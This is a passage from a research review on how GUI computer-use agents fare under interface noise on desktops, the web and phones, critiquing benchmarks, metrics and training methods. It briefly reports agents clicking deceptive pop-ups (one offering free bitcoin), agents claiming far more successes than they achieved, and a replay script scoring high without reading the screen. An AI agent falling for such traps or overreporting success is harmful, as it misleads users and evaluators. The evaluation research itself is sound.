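| Behavioural | How the interface responds to actions | 23.1% |
| Visual | Appearance and layout, as with a cookie banner or tiny text | 16.0% |

The effects of individual noise types vary much more widely. Blurring the page or washing out its colours had almost no effect, while incoming calls, drop-down phone notifications and a web page embedded inside another each made the agents fail every task they had solved in the clean runs. But each type has only about five tasks (207 across 42 types), so an agent that solved two of the five in the clean run shows a 100% loss if it fails those two under noise. Calls and drop-down notifications also occur only in the phone tests, so the high figure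 for temporal noise may partly reflect how fragile the two phone agents were.

The agents also choose their targets in different ways, and under visual noise this seems to matter:

| Agent | How it chooses where to act | Relative degradation under visual noise |
|---|---|---|
| OpenManus | Tool calls, without screenshots | 6.2% |
| Claude Computer Use | Screen coordinates | 6.6% |
| Self-Operating Computer | Screen coordinates | 10.1% |
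| Mobile-Agent-E | Screen coordinates | 12.5% |
| WebVoyager | Listed elements | 20.0% |
| Browser-Use | Listed elements | 41.4% |
| AppAgent | Listed elements | 62.5% |

Agents that click on a point of the screen lost less than agents that first pick an item from a list of buttons and fields. One possible reason is that the list no longer matches the screen once something covers or moves part of it. Wu and colleagues are right to treat the pattern as exploratory, because the agents differ in many other ways and the phone results come from very few tasks. Each phone agent solved only 14 tasks in the clean runs, so losses of 12.5% and 62.5% (one eighth and five eighths) mean that both started with eight successes in this category, and that one fell to seven and the other to three. OpenManus's low figure is also not evidence of good visual perception, since it doesn't look at the screen.

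### What the safety score counts

RealGUINoise also gives each trajectory a safety score of 1 if no step was unsafe and 0 otherwise, and reports the average. The researchers listed the unsafe actions and consequences for each task in advance.

Noise lowered this score for all seven agents. The web agents' scores fell by between 3.2% and 20.3% in relative terms, with the largest drop for Claude Computer Use, from 98.6% to 78.6%. Both phone agents scored 100% on clean runs. With noise, Mobile-Agent-E fell to 80.0% and AppAgent to 54.3%.

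Wu and colleagues conclude that noise makes agents more prone to unsafe behaviour, but their clean and noisy runs don't always offer the same opportunities for it. In one of their shopping tasks, the noise is a deceptive banner. An agent told to search for a white dress clicked on the banner and landed on a page announcing that it had been hijacked, which stands in for a harmful outcome. The agent searched that page's source code for the dress, then returned to the shop and ran out of steps soon after entering the right search. The clean version of the shop has no such banner, so no agent could have made this mistake there.

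Part of the fall in safety therefore comes from adding traps to the page. Clicking on them is still a real failure that users would want to know about. But to show that noise makes agents careless in general, a study would have to compare unsafe actions that were equally available in clean and disturbed runs. Some of these traps are close to hostile content, and Wu and colleagues call part of their noise "deception-adjacent". The 20 points that Claude Computer Use lost can't be divided between such tricks and ordinary nuisances.

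### Differences between trajectories

Two successful runs can also differ in how much trouble the agent had. Wu and colleagues measure this with the Action Difference Rate, or ADR, which they adapted from a measure of errors in speech recognition. It treats each step as a unit made up of the screen before, the action, and the screen after. The judge lines up the disturbed trajectory with a clean one and counts the fewest edits that would turn one into the other:

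> ADR = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substituted steps, D the number of steps missing from the disturbed run, I the number of extra steps in it, and N the length of the clean run. Differences that don't matter to the task, such as the cursor's position, don't count.

In the invented Bing example from the previous section, the clean run took seven steps, and the disturbed run took one extra step to close the backup reminder. That is one insertion, so the ADR is 1/7, or about 0.14. The ADR can exceed 1 if the disturbed run contains many extra steps.

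The averages in RealGUINoise are far higher, ranging from 0.79 for AppAgent to 1.34 for Self-Operating Computer, so there were often as many edits as steps in the clean run. A high ADR isn't necessarily bad. Self-Operating Computer also had the highest success rate under noise, perhaps because it kept trying other routes. AppAgent had the lowest ADR and the lowest success rate, possibly because it gave up early. Of the four noise categories, visual noise had the highest ADR, 1.15, but reduced task completion the least.

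Wu and colleagues focus most on the pairs in which both runs succeeded, where ADR still averaged 0.81. Among those pairs, ADR was 1.60 for a box with a very small close button and 1.40 for a fake search bar, but only 0.24 for shadows behind the text. They take this as a sign that noise substantially changes what agents do even when the result is the same.

The average of 0.81 can't establish that, because Wu and colleagues never compared clean runs with other clean runs. In the Bing task, an agent might type the address of the search engine page instead of opening two menus. Compared with the seven-step run, this undisturbed run has one substitution and two deletions. Its ADR is therefore 0.43, three times the effect of the reminder. Wu and colleagues did check their calculation by making a known number of edits to recorded trajectories and confirming that the ADR matched. This shows that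 the judge can count edits, but it doesn't show how many edits normally separate two clean runs.

Real runs can differ even more. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of agents' speed, one agent cleaned up a column of film titles five times without disturbance. It got full marks every time, using 7, 6, 5, 6 and 2 batches of actions. In the longest run it entered formulas row by row, and in the shortest it filled all 28 cells at once. If each batch counts as a step, turning the seven-step run into the two-step run takes at least five deletions, so the ADR is at least 0.71 with the long run as the reference, or 2.5 with the short one. This is an extreme case, since the longest and shortest of five runs differed by only one batch on a typical task in that benchmark. But runs of equal length can still take different routes, so the difference in length gives only a minimum for the ADR.

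The differences among noise types are better evidence than the average. Ordinary variation between runs should affect shadows and fake search bars alike, unless the tasks differ, so the gap between 0.24 and 1.40 suggests that some noise does send agents on detours. To correct the average, Wu and colleagues could calculate the ADR between their three clean runs of each task and subtract it. They could do this from the stored trajectories, without running any agent again.

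Bai and colleagues use process measures that are easier to interpret. Their scripts check several milestones in each task, so an agent gets credit for the part it completed. They also had computer science students do the tasks to estimate how much extra work is unavoidable. People needed an average of 7.0 steps on the clean sites and 9.7 with pop-ups, so the pop-ups account for about three steps. OpenAI's o4-mini went from 48.6 steps to 65.9. Bai and colleagues also compare the successes an agent declares with those the scripts confirm, which a pass rate alone doesn't show. In the worst case, an agent declared 5.3 times as many successes as it had achieved.

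### How much undisturbed runs vary, and why

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that Agent S3, a framework using GPT-5, solved about 78% of OSWorld tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten. On roughly four tasks in ten, the agent succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. Comparing a single clean run with a single disturbed run of such a task would often show damage or an improvement that the disturbance did not cause.

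Scores on longer tasks can vary even more between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on business software and gives partial credit. It reset the machine to the same state before each run, but one model still scored 0 on one attempt and 0.679 on another attempt at the same task.

Removing the randomness in how a language model chooses its words does not always make its runs agree. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested this on three smaller models by always taking the most probable output. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. The Qwen model's single-run success rate was 29.3%; if its runs had been identical, the two rates would have matched. Because a model run this way always gives the same output for the same input, small differences in the machine, perhaps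 in timing, must have changed the outcome.

For three stronger models, they changed other things and again measured the share of tasks solved in all three runs:

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Two of the three runs with cosmetic changes | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Clearer instructions and a plan from earlier runs | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

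The clearer instructions stated what the checker would look for. They helped all three models, which suggests that some of the original variation came from agents interpreting vague requests differently. The researchers made the plans by summarising what had worked and failed in earlier runs, then refining the summary once. The plans helped GPT-5 and Kimi but not Claude. The researchers suspect this is because Claude often used code, whose effects the summarising tool couldn't detect. The tool also had access to the true outcomes of earlier runs, which an agent in ordinary use often would not have.

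The row with cosmetic changes is a small noise test with the baseline that ADR lacks. It compares three runs across slightly different environments with three runs in the same environment, so both sides include ordinary variation. Claude reliably solved a net 20 fewer tasks with the changes, a drop that is unlikely to be chance by McNemar's test. GPT-5's net loss of 10 tasks and Kimi's of one could both be chance. Claude's single-run success fell only from 70.2% to 67.5%, so the changes hurt its consistency more than its average.

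McNemar's test on fully reliable tasks misses smaller changes, such as a task that drops from two successes in three runs to one. To detect these changes, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues take the difference in the number of successes on each task and apply the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and tests whether gains or losses dominate. Testers could analyse any paired noise experiment the same way if they keep the result of every run.

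### The replay agent

Repeated runs raise another problem when the environment never changes. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) built an agent that doesn't look at the screen. They ran a leading model on a benchmark and saved the actions from one successful run of each task it solved. Their replay agent, a script of about one megabyte, repeats those clicks and keystrokes in the same order.

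| Benchmark | Source model's success rate | Replay agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld (96 of 201 tasks) | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | 45.7% | 6.9% |

The replay agent's source model was Gemini 3 Pro on MobileWorld, a set of phone tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 on the other two benchmarks. OSWorld and MobileWorld start each task from the same state every time, so a click that hit the right button once will usually work again. D'Oro and colleagues designed DigiWorld to prevent this. Its 15 Android apps vary in their data, colours, layout and opening screen, and the tasks vary in details such as the sum to be paid. This gives over 3.2 million combinations. On DigiWorld, the replay agent succeeds only on simple tasks such as logging out, where the button is always in the same place.

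D'Oro and colleagues also prove that, in a fully deterministic environment, the replay agent's expected success rate equals the source model's pass@k. If the model solves a task with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds and leaves a recording to replay is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The recording always works again because nothing in the environment changes, so this is also the replay agent's chance of success on that task, and averaging it over the tasks gives pass@k. A model with some chance of solving each task can therefore supply a replay agent that scores close to 100%, if it makes enough attempts.

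*SaaS-Bench* recommends pass@k for showing how much runs vary, but D'Oro and colleagues think it is unsuitable for computer use. They point out that it comes from programming tests, where a tester can generate several programs, run each in isolation and discard the failures. A computer-use agent's failed attempts can leave changes that someone has to undo. An agent that books the wrong room twice before booking Room 4 passes under pass@3, but in a real office somebody would have to cancel two bookings. D'Oro and colleagues are surely right about this, although pass@k is still a fair measure of the narrower matter of whether an agent can do a task at all.

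An agent can score highly on an unchanging benchmark without reading the screen, so a high score alone doesn't prove that it did. This doesn't mean that the models in the table had memorised the tasks. Adding noise defeats only recordings of clean runs, because a replayed click would land on the pop-up. With the fixed schedules that Zhou and colleagues use, a recording of a successful disturbed run would include the key press that closes the reminder at step 4. RealGUINoise also builds its noise into fixed copies of pages and apps. To the extent that these copies behave the same way every time, a script that replays successful runs without reading the screen could expect a score equal to the benchmark's pass@3 under noise.

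Testers can avoid this by preparing several versions of each disturbance, with different timing and positions, and giving every agent the same set. In a talk recounted in AI Engineer's *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), D'Oro also advises testers to replay successful runs on their own benchmark, which takes few resources and would reveal the problem directly.

Varying the conditions makes a score's uncertainty harder to estimate. If an agent solves a task in all three runs, its true success rate may still be below 100%, but the usual textbook formula gives a margin of error of zero. D'Oro and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which here spans 44% to 100%. In their simulation with three runs per configuration, 95% intervals from the textbook formula contained the true value only 25% of the time, while Wilson intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

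To estimate the uncertainty in a whole benchmark's score, they repeatedly resample the results at random and see how much the average moves. When they resampled only the runs, the 95% intervals contained the true score 17% of the time. Resampling the configurations as well raised this to 56%, and adding the tasks raised it to 95%. Most noise tests repeat a fixed set of tasks a few times, so the uncertainty they leave out comes mainly from the choice of tasks. Ten more runs of each phone task in RealGUINoise would measure quite precisely how AppAgent and Mobile-Agent-E do on those 35 tasks, but would provide little evidence of how they would do on other tasks.

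## Pop-ups, lost focus and broken connections on desktops and the web

Sun and colleagues tested nine models on AgentHijack, which applies nine everyday disturbances to each OSWorld task. The table shows success rates for three of them. UI-TARS-1.5-7B had the highest clean score, UI-TARS-7B-DPO is an earlier model of the same size and family, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best among the closed general-purpose models.

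| Disturbance | UI-TARS-7B-DPO | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 16.20% | 24.21% | 8.11% |
| Pop-ups | 13.09% | 10.28% | 5.20% |
| Half-size screenshot | 10.03% | 11.69% | 6.98% |
| Fifty red stars on the screen | 13.41% | 23.31% | 6.64% |
| Caption across the bottom | 15.59% | 22.75% | 6.28% |
| Unrelated program open | 13.85% | 19.25% | 2.76% |
| Accidental touch | 13.97% | 22.54% | 4.61% |
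| All windows minimised | 13.61% | 20.84% | 2.78% |
| No internet | 13.33% | 22.02% | 7.02% |
| Locked screen | 8.31% | 10.48% | 7.81% |
| Average of the nine | 12.80% | 18.13% | 5.56% |

UI-TARS-1.5-7B lost a quarter of its successes on average across the noisy runs. The published average loss is 18.74% because it includes the clean run. Pop-ups cut its successes by more than half, while the red stars lowered its score by only 0.9 points, or about three tasks. A better clean score did not guarantee a better score with pop-ups, since UI-TARS-7B-DPO solved a third fewer tasks than UI-TARS-1.5-7B on a clean machine but more when pop-ups appeared.

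Pop-ups, the half-size screenshot and the locked screen together account for 73% of the points UI-TARS-1.5-7B lost, and all three are harsher than their everyday versions. The agent can't close the painted pop-ups, and the UI-TARS models don't have the password for the locked screen. Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose prompt includes the password, lost only about one task to the locked screen. The half-size screenshot shrinks the image of a full-size desktop, so every button is half its usual width in pixels. On a real low-resolution display, buttons usually keep their size in pixels and fill more of the screen, which may be why UiPath's agents did better on small displays than on large ones. UI-TARS-1.5-7B's relative degradation averages 10% across the other six disturbances.

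The general-purpose models scored too low to show much about the effect of pop-ups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 4.23% of the tasks (about 16) without interference and 1.41% (about 5) with pop-ups. It scored 27.1% within 15 steps in the official results for the repaired edition of OSWorld, so AgentHijack's set-up probably held it back. All nine models tested are also old by now.

### How the agents went wrong

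Sun and colleagues describe three kinds of failure, with examples from runs of UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

When something cluttered the screen, the agents often clicked in the wrong place or on something they didn't need. In one run, the button for the next step was visible, but the agent clicked on the pop-up beside it. With a caption, stars or a smaller picture, some clicks landed next to their target. With a second program open, the agents sometimes worked in the wrong window. Each needless click also used up one of their few steps, which the paper limits to 15 in one passage and 10 in another.

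When something outside the agent's control changed the screen, the agent tended to attribute the change to its own last action. In one run, it was creating a Python file when the tester's stray click opened a menu. The agent's history included its own actions and the screenshots that followed them, but not the stray click, so the menu appeared to result from the agent's last action. It continued from the menu and tried to save a file it hadn't yet created. In another run, the tester minimised every window, and the agent concluded that its previous action had closed the program. This mistake may lead an agent to abandon or undo a step that had worked.

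When the machine was broken from the start, the agent acted as if nothing was wrong. It kept issuing actions that needed the internet when there was no connection, and it kept trying to log in at a locked screen that it couldn't unlock.

These are selected examples, and the paper doesn't report how often each failure occurred. Stars and captions seem to have rarely caused misclicks that made a task fail, since they lowered UI-TARS-1.5-7B's score by only 0.9 and 1.5 points. Losing the internet lowered it by just 2.2 points, presumably because most OSWorld tasks use desktop programs that work offline.

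### Failed clicks and altered rules on websites

StressWeb has better evidence on repeated actions, because Bai and colleagues counted them. They wrote 149 tasks, then had an automated pipeline build ten working websites to support them, including a shop, a calendar, an email service and a ride-hailing service. People checked and corrected the sites. The agent attempts each task once on the clean site and once under each of six disturbances, with a limit of 100 steps. It sees the current screenshot, two earlier ones, the page's code, and a full history of its actions and their outcomes.

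The scores are the percentage of checkpoints passed. Eight models took part, and the table shows their average and three individual results:

| Condition | Average | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | about 54% | 55.0% | 55.5% | 61.4% |
| Clutter in the page's code | 49.8% | 51.5% | 49.6% | 57.9% |
| Tilted, shifted or resized elements | 45.8% | 41.6% | 49.1% | 54.8% |
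| Actions that fail at random | 46.1% | 47.7% | 45.5% | 54.0% |
| Pop-ups | 43.0% | 42.3% | 39.8% | 50.3% |
| Double click needed, with a notice | 31.3% | 39.0% | 29.0% | 38.3% |
| Double click needed, no notice | 26.2% | 28.9% | 23.4% | 33.7% |

In the fourth condition, each action fails with a probability of 0.35, and the agent has to retry it. An action then needs 1/(1 − 0.35), or about 1.5, attempts on average, so a seven-step task should take about 10.8 steps. The computer science students who served as the human baseline took 10.3 steps and passed every checkpoint. GPT-5.2 lost 10 points, a relative drop of 18%.

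In the last two conditions, some buttons and links respond only to a double click. When there is no notice, a single click selects the item, and the user has to work out that it needs a double click. The students needed less than one extra step on average. The agents lost about half their score, and a written notice of the rule helped them only a little.

Many of the agents kept repeating an action that didn't work. Bai and colleagues found identical consecutive actions in 58.4% of clean runs, 83.2% of runs with failing actions, and 96% or more of runs that needed double clicks. The longest series was 92 identical actions in a run of at most 100. Repeating an action is the right response when clicks fail at random, so the 83.2% doesn't by itself indicate a problem. But at the failure rate in those runs, the chance of three failures in a row is only 4%. An agent that tried the same click three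 times and then something else would cope with both the random failures and the double-click requirement.

The clean scores are oddly low for tasks that people completed every time in seven steps. The models averaged 49 to 80 steps on the clean sites, so many of them were already struggling with the sites or with the software that carried out their actions. When GPT-5.2 was not told about the double-click rule, it averaged 95.7 steps, so most of its runs must have ended at or near the limit. StressWeb therefore shows how disturbances affect agents that are already inefficient, and the losses could be smaller for agents that do the clean tasks quickly.

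### Broken connections

In AgentHijack, the internet connection stays down for the whole run. Most web faults are temporary, and reloading the page fixes them. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) simulates temporary faults with a proxy, a program that relays messages between the agent and the website. The proxy can hold a page back for ten seconds, replace it with an error page, or delay the scripts that make its buttons work. The agent and the site need no changes, so the method works with any benchmark that runs over a network.

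Kara and colleagues ran the agents on GPT-4o on three web benchmarks. They also tried adding an instruction to reload the page after a temporary error:

| Benchmark | No fault | Server error | Network error | Network error, told to reload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 7.1% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 7.1% | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| WebVoyager | 42.0% | 30.0% | 2.0% | 41.0% |

On WebArena, network errors cut the average run from 12.6 steps to 3.2, because the agent declared the task impossible almost at once. It should often have kept trying. Sun and colleagues saw the opposite problem in AgentHijack, where the agent never stopped trying even though the machine was disconnected and giving up would have been right. Temporary and permanent faults can look the same on the first error page, so a sensible agent would reload once or twice and then report the problem. A test needs both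 kinds of fault to show whether an agent does this.

The instruction to reload restored nearly all of the lost performance on WebVoyager and about 40% of it on WebArena. On REAL it did not help, although the agent kept going for 19 steps instead of 6. Failure to recognize that an error may be temporary therefore explains only part of the agents' lost performance.

The software around the model also affects how well an agent handles faults. The WebVoyager agent returns to Google when it encounters an error, which may explain why server errors hurt it relatively little. Script delays of more than five seconds clearly harmed the agents that control the browser through Playwright. The WebVoyager agent uses Selenium instead, and only delays of more than 30 seconds harmed it.

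Kara and colleagues also report, without giving figures, that agents usually handled harmless pop-ups correctly when these had a close button. But when a pop-up offered free bitcoin, GPT-4o clicked to accept in 109 of 112 tasks. That pop-up is hostile rather than interface noise. AgentHijack's pop-ups resemble it more than they resemble the harmless ones, so the large losses they cause may be a poor guide to how agents handle ordinary notices.

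### AgentHijack's remedy

Sun and colleagues try to fix all three failures with a system called AgentHijack-Agent. It combines a retrained UI-TARS-1.5-7B with an onlooker model that monitors the screen. By default, the onlooker is the same retrained model with different prompts.

The retraining uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. The agent attempts each task four times, and each attempt has a randomly chosen visual disturbance. An attempt earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, with a penalty for badly formatted output. The method then compares each attempt's reward r with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the group:

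> advantage = (r − μ) / σ

If one of four attempts succeeds, its advantage is about +1.7 and each failure's is about −0.6. Training then makes the successful attempt's actions more likely and the failed attempts' actions less likely. Because the attempts face different clutter, a habit that works only on a clean screen should receive less reward over time. If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so the software replaces one failure with a stored success if it has one.

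Before a task, the onlooker checks the first screenshot for a login screen or a lost connection. If it finds either, it requests a fix, and the agent starts work once the problem is resolved. During the task, the onlooker compares the screenshots from before and after each action and adds a one-sentence description of the change to the agent's history. This is meant to keep the agent from attributing outside events to its own actions.

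The full system raised the clean score from 24.21% to 27.80% and the average under the nine disturbances from 18.13% to 22.34%. The two largest gains, with pop-ups and the locked screen, make up more than half of the total improvement under disturbance:

| Condition | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | AgentHijack-Agent | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 24.21% | 27.80% | 3.59 |
| Pop-ups | 10.28% | 21.51% | 11.23 |
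| Locked screen | 10.48% | 20.15% | 9.67 |
| Average of the other seven | 20.34% | 22.77% | 2.43 |

On those seven, the system gained less than it did on a clean machine, so most of the improvement there could come from the agent being better in general. The gain after an accidental touch was only 1.83 points, which is weak evidence that the onlooker stops agents from mistaking outside changes for the results of their own actions. The gain may be small partly because the onlooker is prompted to report the main visual difference "caused by the action", which implies that the action caused the change.

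The pop-up gain is large, but the agent practised on painted pop-ups, which reward ignoring a pop-up and not closing it.

Much of the gain on the locked screen probably comes from the permission to ask for a repair. If the onlooker had unlocked every screen, the system should have scored about 27.80%, the same as in clean runs. Its actual score of 20.15% fits an onlooker that succeeded in about 56% of runs, assuming that the agent scored 10.48% in the rest, like the base model. Unlocking the same share of screens for the base model would have raised its score to about 18.1%. On these assumptions, nearly 8 of the 9.67 points gained come from the repair and about 2 from a better agent. Asking for help at a locked screen is sensible, but a fair comparison would give the base model the same option, or the password.

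The same check helped much less when the internet was disconnected, adding 1.07 points. A lock screen is obvious in the first screenshot, but a lost connection may not show until the agent opens a page.

Sun and colleagues also drew their 128 training tasks from AgentHijack, and the scores cover those tasks as well as the rest. Some of the gain may therefore come from training on tasks that were also used for testing.

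### Training with and without noise

Zhou and colleagues report trained and untrained tasks separately. They also start from UI-TARS-1.5-7B and test it on OSWorld-Noisy, where one real interruption occurs during each of 300 tasks. The untrained model's pass@8 fell from 22.7% without noise to 20.3% with it, a loss of seven tasks. Since pass@8 counts a task as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds, the loss in single runs may be larger.

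Their training method, ENVS, first searches for successful trajectories and then trains on them:

1. At each step, the untrained model proposes 32 actions. The software groups similar ones, such as clicks on nearby points, and keeps up to three of the most common groups.
2. The current virtual machine carries out the most common action. For each alternative, another machine repeats the earlier steps and then branches off.
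3. OSWorld's checker scores the end of every branch, and the software discards the failures.
4. The successful branches become examples that pair a situation with the action to take. The model trains on them once.

Easy tasks produce many successes and would dominate the training, so ENVS gives each example from task i the weight

> wᵢ = (1 − SRᵢ)^β / Tᵢ, up to a fixed maximum

SRᵢ is the share of search attempts that succeeded, Tᵢ is the number of examples from the task, and β sets how strongly to favour hard tasks. For example, an easy task might have 200 examples and 80% success, while a hard one has 10 examples and 20% success. The easy task would have 20 times the influence of the hard one without weights, but with β = 1 the hard task has four times the influence of the easy one, as long as its examples' weights stay below the maximum.

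The comparison method, ARPO, is online reinforcement learning: the model keeps making new attempts during training and learns from each group of them, much as in AgentHijack's remedy. Zhou and colleagues trained each method once on clean machines and once with noise, and tested all four results in both conditions:

| Training | Clean pass@8 | Noisy pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 20.3% |
| ENVS, clean trajectories | 30.3% | 28.3% |
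| ENVS, noisy trajectories | 29.0% | 29.0% |
| Online learning, clean | 26.7% | 23.7% |
| Online learning, noisy | 22.3% | 21.7% |

Under noise, ENVS did almost equally well whether or not its training trajectories contained interruptions. The two scores, 28.3% and 29.0%, differ by two tasks. Most of the improvement under noise therefore came from getting better at the tasks, and training on interruptions added little that this test could detect.

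Online learning with noise did much worse, plausibly because noise makes successes rarer. The method learns only from groups of attempts that contain both successes and failures. With eight attempts per group, 99% of groups are mixed if the agent succeeds half the time, but only 34% if it succeeds one time in twenty. ENVS avoids this problem by collecting its successes before training starts.

But the results don't show that online learning is unsuited to teaching recovery. On the 86 training tasks, the model trained online with noise solved 54 under noise, and the untrained model solved 57. Zhou and colleagues attribute this drop to flaws in online learning, but the drop is only three tasks, and they did not repeat the training for every method. On the other 214 tasks, the noisy versions of ENVS and online learning each solved 11, so the whole gap between them comes from tasks they had practised.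 Sun and colleagues also got large gains under pop-ups with a similar online method, though with painted disturbances and the onlooker's help.

The 214 other tasks are also a poor test of recovery. Zhou and colleagues trained on the tasks that the base model sometimes solved, so most of the remaining tasks were ones it couldn't do at all. It solved only five of the 214 without interruptions, which left almost no successes that an interruption could turn into failures.

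Pass@8 probably also favours ENVS. On 54 sampled screens, the model trained with clean ENVS chose among the equivalent of 3.1 actions, compared with 2.4 for the untrained model and 1.9 after clean online learning. An agent that varies its approach is more likely to succeed at least once in eight attempts, even if its average attempt is no better. Single-run success rates would show how much of the advantage remains.

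Noisy training did have one benefit outside the main test, on questions where the right answer is to decline to point at anything. The untrained model scored 14.8% on these, clean ENVS 1.9% and noisy ENVS 16.7%. This could matter when a dialog box covers the button an agent is looking for, since the agent should not click where it expects the button to be.

### Getting back on course after a mistake

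An agent that clicks on the wrong thing in a pop-up has to undo its own mistake. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can return to the point where things went wrong. They started with successful runs on OSWorld and WindowsAgentArena, a similar benchmark for Windows, and kept only those that succeeded on every replay. They then stopped a run partway, let a model take it off course, and gave the agent a limited number of steps to get back.

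The agent counted as having recovered if the screen matched the original and replaying the remaining actions of the original run still completed the task. The replay catches damage that doesn't show on the screen, such as a changed settings file.

Agents that carried on with the task rarely restored the earlier state. When Bang and colleagues used a separate recovery procedure, with a picture of the target screen and information about its hidden state, the restoration rate rose more than tenfold. The models can evidently undo many mistakes when told exactly what to restore. But this test is stricter than ordinary recovery. An agent can often finish a task another way without restoring anything, so the low rate among agents that carried on doesn't mean they would have failed the task.

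In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured whether agents finish a task after taking over from another agent that has made a mistake. They collected 1,500 failed OSWorld runs from 12 agents, and experts found the first decisive mistake in each. Each of the resulting 1,216 test cases replays a run up to that mistake, and sometimes a few steps beyond it, before the new agent takes over.

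| Agent | Takes over right after the mistake | Takes over five steps later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.1 with a separate grounding model | 55.8% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 55.1% | 33.5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 39.6% | 23.3% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 40.7% | 19.0% |
| RoTS-7B | 43.5% | 26.7% |

Every agent succeeded far less often when there were delays, which suggests that an agent should check the screen after each click. But noticing a mistake was not enough to fix it. GPT-5.1 recognised the error in about a third of cases with or without the grounding model, but completed more than twice as many tasks with it, so some of what looks like poor recovery is inaccurate clicking.

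Bu and colleagues trained their own model, RoTS-7B, on 800,000 examples, some of them from attempts to recover from errors made during training. It did only slightly better than OpenCUA-7B right after a mistake, but 7.7 points better five steps later. This is consistent with practice at recovery having helped, though the two models differ in other ways too. Bu and colleagues switched off notifications and automatic updates to make the runs repeatable, so the model practised on agents' mistakes and not on interface noise.

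### Newer models

Tests with newer models suggest that mild visual changes do limited harm. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made cosmetic changes to the desktop, altering its wallpaper, cursor size, icons and time zone and moving the dock, the bar of program icons, to another edge of the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.6's single-run score fell by 2.7 points, but one of the three runs in the altered condition used the original desktop, so the loss in the altered runs alone was probably about four points.

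Heavier noise still lowers agents' scores, and how much depends on the software around the model. Wu and colleagues report that in RealGUINoise, whose agents ran on recent models, visual noise reduced the pass@3 score of Claude Computer Use by 6.6% and that of Browser-Use by 41.4%. None of these tests includes the models that now lead OSWorld-Verified, such as Claude Fable 5. Those models complete most of the tasks without added noise, so running them on a test like AgentHijack would provide far more successes to disrupt and could show the effect of each disturbance much more precisely.

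## Interruptions and failed actions on phones

A phone usually shows one app at a time, so an interruption that would cover a corner of a desktop can fill the whole screen. The agent has to deal with it before continuing, and the right response depends on the interruption. Suppose an agent is booking Room 4 in a phone's calendar app. It should dismiss an update prompt, clear an incoming call without answering it, and wait if a page is still loading. If the calendar asks for access to the user's contacts, the agent probably has to allow it, because it needs the team's addresses for the invitations. It should refuse a request for the phone's location, because the booking doesn't depend on it.

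Fixed rules handle such choices only partly. *PrecogUI* (2026), a phone agent, sorts system pop-ups by type and presses the safest button, such as Cancel, Deny or "Allow only while in use". This protects the user's privacy, but some apps stop working when denied a permission.

The usual phone benchmarks barely cover any of this. *MobileExplorer* (2026), a paper on making phone agents faster, notes that alarms, calls and message notifications are largely absent from AndroidWorld. RealGUINoise includes calls, but only in a few tasks.

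### Permission requests, warnings and crashes in D-GARA

D-GARA interrupts agents in commercial apps with dialogs, and an agent's response affects what happens next. For example, an agent that grants the location request in the navigation app Amap then has to return from the settings screen to the map.

Chen and colleagues wrote 152 tasks for eight apps, covering shopping, social media, video, maps and travel. Network notices, such as a lost Wi-Fi connection, interrupt 65 tasks, and warnings about a low battery or an overheating phone interrupt 43. Update prompts and feedback forms account for 16, permission requests for 14, and crashes and freezes for 14. After each action, the software checks the phone's layout file and passes the task as soon as the goal appears there, so an agent isn't penalized for detours. It isn't penalized for granting every permission either, although a user might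 well object.

Besides success rates, Chen and colleagues report a robust success rate:

> RSR = tasks solved both with and without the interruption / tasks solved without it

The agents in the main test received the positions of buttons and fields from the layout file, so they didn't have to work them out from the picture:

| Agent | Clean | Interrupted | Relative degradation | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
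| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.3% | 68.4% | 14.8% | 73.8% |
| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 60.5% | 12.4% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.1% | 46.1% | 33.3% | 53.3% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 59.9% | 27.0% | 55.0% | 39.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-72B | 50.7% | 39.5% | 22.1% | 48.1% |

RSR makes the interruptions look more harmful than they were because it counts the tasks an agent lost when interrupted but not the ones it gained. UI-TARS solved 77 tasks on the clean phone and failed 40 of them when interrupted, which gives its RSR of 48.1%. But it also solved 23 tasks with interruptions that it had failed without them. An interruption rarely makes a task easier, so most of these gains must be ordinary variation between runs, and similar variation presumably accounts for some of the 40 losses.

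This affects the paper's conclusion that the two agents trained specifically to operate interfaces, AgentCPM and UI-TARS, were the least robust. AgentCPM was the least robust on either measure, but UI-TARS had a smaller relative degradation than Qwen2.5-VL, a general model. GPT-4o's result is also uncertain. It lost 35 tasks and gained 22, and by McNemar's test, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine. The other four agents' losses are statistically significant at the usual 5% level, though UI-TARS's is only narrowly so.

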